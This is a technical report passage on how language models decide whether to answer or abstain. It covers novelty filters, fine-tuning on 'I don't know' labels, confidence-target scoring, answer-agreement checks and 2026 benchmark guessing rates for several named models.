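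How often the refusal is false also depends on what counts as knowing. If a model gets a fact right only for some wordings of the question, it knows the fact under the generous definition, so "I don't know" is false. Behavioral calibration avoids this dispute because it concerns the answer the model is about to give. "I can't answer this reliably" would be accurate under either definition.

### The case for a novelty filter as a precaution

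A novelty filter is easier to defend if its message describes what the filter does. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot on 5,000 questions from patients' letters and finds that 3% of the answers are wrong. That error rate applies to questions like those in the letters. The hospital has no measured error rate for questions about veterinary doses, so it might sensibly decline to show an answer to one even if the model would probably get it right. The message could be "We haven't tested this system on questions like yours", which is true whatever the model knows, as long as the filter is good at measuring resemblance to the test questions.

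The worst-case argument that motivated distance awareness in classifiers supports this policy. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, declining the unfamiliar ones avoided 100 wrong answers and withheld 50 right ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

A filter can also detect unfamiliar subjects regardless of phrasing. In *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models*, Luo, Xiao and Ma (2024) built one that runs before the model answers. Their motivating example was ChatGPT's description of Skytrofa, a drug for short stature caused by a lack of growth hormone, as a treatment for a rare lung disorder.

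Their method first extracts the named concepts from a prompt, because they found that style and formatting would otherwise distort the score. It discards very common words, then asks the model to explain each remaining concept in a short paragraph. Next it blanks out the concept's name and asks the model to recover it from the explanation. The probability of recovering the name is the concept's familiarity score. If there are several concepts, the method averages their scores, giving more weight to the rarer ones. It withholds the answer if the result falls below a threshold.

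Luo and colleagues tested this method on 515 prompts about 180 concepts from seven expert fields, and it outperformed the alternatives on all four models they tried. It uses no embeddings or reference set. It should work on an oddly worded question as long as the question names its subject, which the dialect question about the Eiffel Tower does not do.

The filter can still pass a question about a familiar subject when the model lacks the answer. A model that had learned about Orlbeck from recital listings might recover his name from its own explanation without knowing where he was born. The test set probably favoured the method, since 74 of the 180 concepts were fictional and a model can't know anything about those.

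So the precaution is a sound way to limit where a developer lets the model operate, but passing the filter does not show that the model can answer a question. If the hospital's chatbot gets 3% of ordinary questions wrong, the filter will not identify those questions.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can train the model itself to say "I don't know" instead of adding a filter. They usually do this in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model learns from the fine-tuning questions it cannot answer.

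Kang and colleagues use "unfamiliar" in a sense that can mislead, because it is unrelated to embedding distance. For TriviaQA, they had the model answer each question 12 times before fine-tuning and rated a question as more unfamiliar the more answers it got wrong. This report would call those questions unknown, and many of them would look familiar. The test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions and shared their style.

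They reasoned that a model can't learn a useful rule for answering questions about facts it lacks, but can still reduce its training loss by learning which replies usually go with such questions. The best it can do is a single "blind guess", the distribution of replies P that minimises the total loss over the unknown examples:

P = argmin Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the target reply or reward for example i. The blind guess does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever it met a new question it could not answer.

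They tested this with Llama 2 7B. In one experiment on multiple-choice questions, the correct answers for the known training examples were spread evenly over A to D, while the targets for the unknown examples were only B or C. After fine-tuning, the model still favoured the correct letter on test questions it knew. As the questions became less known, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, regardless of the correct answer.

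The experiment on TriviaQA compared three ways of labelling the fine-tuning questions.

| Labels in fine-tuning | Replies to unknown test questions |
|---|---|
| **The true answer for every question** | Mostly wrong answers |
| **"I don't know" for unknown questions, the true answer for the rest** | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| **"I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen without regard to knowledge** | A mixture of wrong answers and "I don't know" |

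The third model was trained on as many "I don't know" examples as the second, but it said "I don't know" equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The meaning of a trained "I don't know" depends on which questions the developer paired it with. If a developer chose those questions by novelty score, the model would presumably learn to decline odd-looking questions, including ones it could answer. Kang and colleagues did not test this, but their account predicts it.

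The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed at random on questions it did not know, since a guess could at least be right. When abstaining scored 0, it abstained on those questions. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, so under the second scheme answering is better than abstaining only if p is above 0.6.

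This training works only if the model's internal states separate the questions it knows from those it does not. Cheang and colleagues tested where that condition fails. They trained Llama 3 8B to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it completed correctly and to refuse 1,000 prompts that led to unassociated errors, which hardly depend on the subject. They then tested it on 200 new prompts of each kind.

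The model refused 82% of the prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, which come from a strong but misleading link to the subject. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously completed correctly. With 200 prompts of each kind, the difference between 28% and 29.5% is within sampling error, so the trained refusals did not separate associated errors from facts the model knew.

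Training directly on associated errors barely helped. The model then refused 33% of new prompts that led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that refusal can generalise only if the training examples share some internal pattern. Unassociated errors have similar hidden states, but associated errors vary as much as their subjects. A thousand examples is a small training set, and more examples or a larger model might reveal a pattern that this experiment missed.

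If the first set of refusal rates applied to all 12,293 of Llama's original answers, the share of correct answers among those the model still gave would rise from 29% to an estimated 51%. The model would also lose about 1,000 of its 3,506 correct answers. Associated errors would rise from 16% to 43% of all errors, so the remaining errors would more often concern subjects the model has learned a lot about.

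### What a confidence target requires

Developers also have to decide how sure a model should be before it answers. Most benchmarks give them little reason to make it cautious. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks and found that nine marked replies only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

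They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 article uses 3.) If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. At 90%, the expected score is 0.6 points, so the model should answer. At 75% it is zero, and at 50% it is −1. If the model gives its best guess for Orlbeck's birthplace a 2% chance of being right, answering would lose 2.92 points on average.

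To apply this rule, a model or its developer needs p, the probability that the answer is right. The formula for Mahalanobis distance does not convert a score of 16, for example, into that probability. The developer would have to collect questions at various distances, grade the model's answers, and record the share that were right in each band of distance. Estimating a share near 75% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 290 graded answers per band. The results would apply only to similar mixtures of questions, because accuracy at the same distance could differ on another subject.

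Even perfect calibration might not make the score useful. Suppose questions about birthplaces all lie at the same distance from the training data, and the model answers half of the questions at that distance correctly. The calibrated score then gives the model a 50% chance of being right about both Einstein's birthplace and Orlbeck's. That is correct on average, but the true chances might be 99% for Einstein and 2% for Orlbeck.

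In the example of 1,000 questions, the model was right on 71% of the familiar questions and 33% of the unfamiliar ones. Neither share reaches 75%, so a developer with a perfectly calibrated novelty detector and a target of 0.75 should have the model decline every question, which would score 0. Answering only the familiar questions would score 600 − 3 × 250 = −150. A signal that perfectly separated known from unknown answers would score 650.

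### Self-assessment and agreement between answers

Two other signals depend on the answer the model produces, so they can give different values to Einstein's birthplace and Orlbeck's. One is the model's assessment of its own answer, measured as the probability it gives to "yes" when a developer shows it the answer and asks whether it is true. The other is agreement between several answers to the same question. Developers still need to check both signals against graded answers before treating them as probabilities.

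In the benchmark of Agnimo and colleagues, two versions of self-assessment reached AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.67 for Llama 2 13B on answers from supplied documents, but they were uninformative for the other two models. The best scores also depended heavily on the task. Agnimo and colleagues ranked all 46 scores by performance on each task, and the rankings for the same model had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks. A developer therefore can't assume that a signal that works on trivia will work on documents.

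The 2026 article by Kalai and colleagues tested both approaches on four much stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. In one condition, the question stated how much credit the model would get for abstaining, which is equivalent to setting a confidence target. To do well, a model had to judge its own chance of being right.

The models declined more often as the target rose. With a penalty of 1 point for errors, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, the stated rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give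 were right, so the models were overconfident.

To check for agreement, the model answered each question twice, then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the user got the first answer, and otherwise the model abstained. The table shows the results without a stated target. The article gives the share of correct answers and the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, so the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

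| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| **GPT-5** | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| **Grok 4** | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and between a seventh and a quarter of the right ones. The share of GPT-5's answers that were right rose from 53% to 75%. This is a much better tradeoff than that of the novelty filter in the 1,000-question example. The check required no reference set or graded answers, but the model had to produce two answers and a judgment for every question.

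The check removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. Without the check, that model had already declined about a third of the questions, compared with 7% or fewer for the other models. It may have declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied, so that more of its remaining errors were ones it repeated.

The main weakness of checking whether a model's answers agree is that the model can repeat an error. Cheang and colleagues found that when a lot of information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, the model concentrates its probability on a few answers linked to that subject, both when it answers correctly and when it makes an associated error. If a model gives "Chicago" most of the probability for Obama's birthplace, it will probably say Chicago twice, and the wrong answer will pass the check. Self-assessment may fail for a related reason,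 since the model judges the answer using the same associations that produced it.

Agreement also lowered the share of correct answers for all four models, so a developer who chose between systems by accuracy alone would reject it. Kalai and colleagues give another example from SimpleQA, where OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. When the models were told the scoring rule, including that there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

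### How often leading models guess

By late 2026, the most capable models differed greatly in how often they guessed. The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions across business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is not the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, or the share of its answers that are wrong.

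In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's other figures imply a far higher rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on the test.

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or 69% of the 32% it did not answer correctly. So a model can answer more questions correctly than any of its rivals and still guess on most of the ones it can't. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives the following results per 1,000 questions.

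| | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 680 | 220 | 100 | 460 | 20 |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 586 | 46 | 368 | 540 | 448 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon when errors are not penalized. Carbon scores higher with an error penalty of 1, and far higher with a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.75.

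Carbon's low rate evidently depended on some process in the model that separates many of the questions it can answer from those it can't. About 93% of the answers it gave (counting only right and wrong ones) were right, and random refusals would leave that percentage unchanged on average. If Carbon had declined at random, it would therefore have to be capable of answering about 93% of the whole test correctly, when the best accuracy on the test at the time was 68%. The benchmark does not identify the process, and these results are no evidence that it involves distance from training data.

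Guessing rates vary widely between models, which suggests that they depend heavily on training choices and not just on how much a model knows. A comparison of two OpenAI models also suggests this. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for the model before it, while accuracy rose only modestly. That test used an older set of questions, so its figures are not comparable with the later ones.

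But a benchmark can't isolate the effect of training. The models also differ in size, data and how much they reason before answering, and Artificial Analysis can observe their replies but not the rewards their developers used. A low rate also doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate must be read alongside accuracy, which falls when a model withholds answers it could have given correctly.

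Some prominent rankings have started to give some credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines the other 360. Its hallucination rate is 10%, because it answered 40 of the 400 questions it didn't get right, and the two parts add 6.0 + 4.5 = 10.5 points to its index. If it instead guesses on 100 of the declined questions and gets half of them right, the total falls to about 10.2. If it gets 75 of them right, the total rises to 10.75. The index therefore rewards this model for declining when it has an even chance of being right, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not.

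It is harder to tell whether such rules change how developers train their models. The clearest evidence that rewards can change guessing is still the small experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which the same 7-billion-parameter model learned to guess or to decline depending on how much reward it lost by abstaining.
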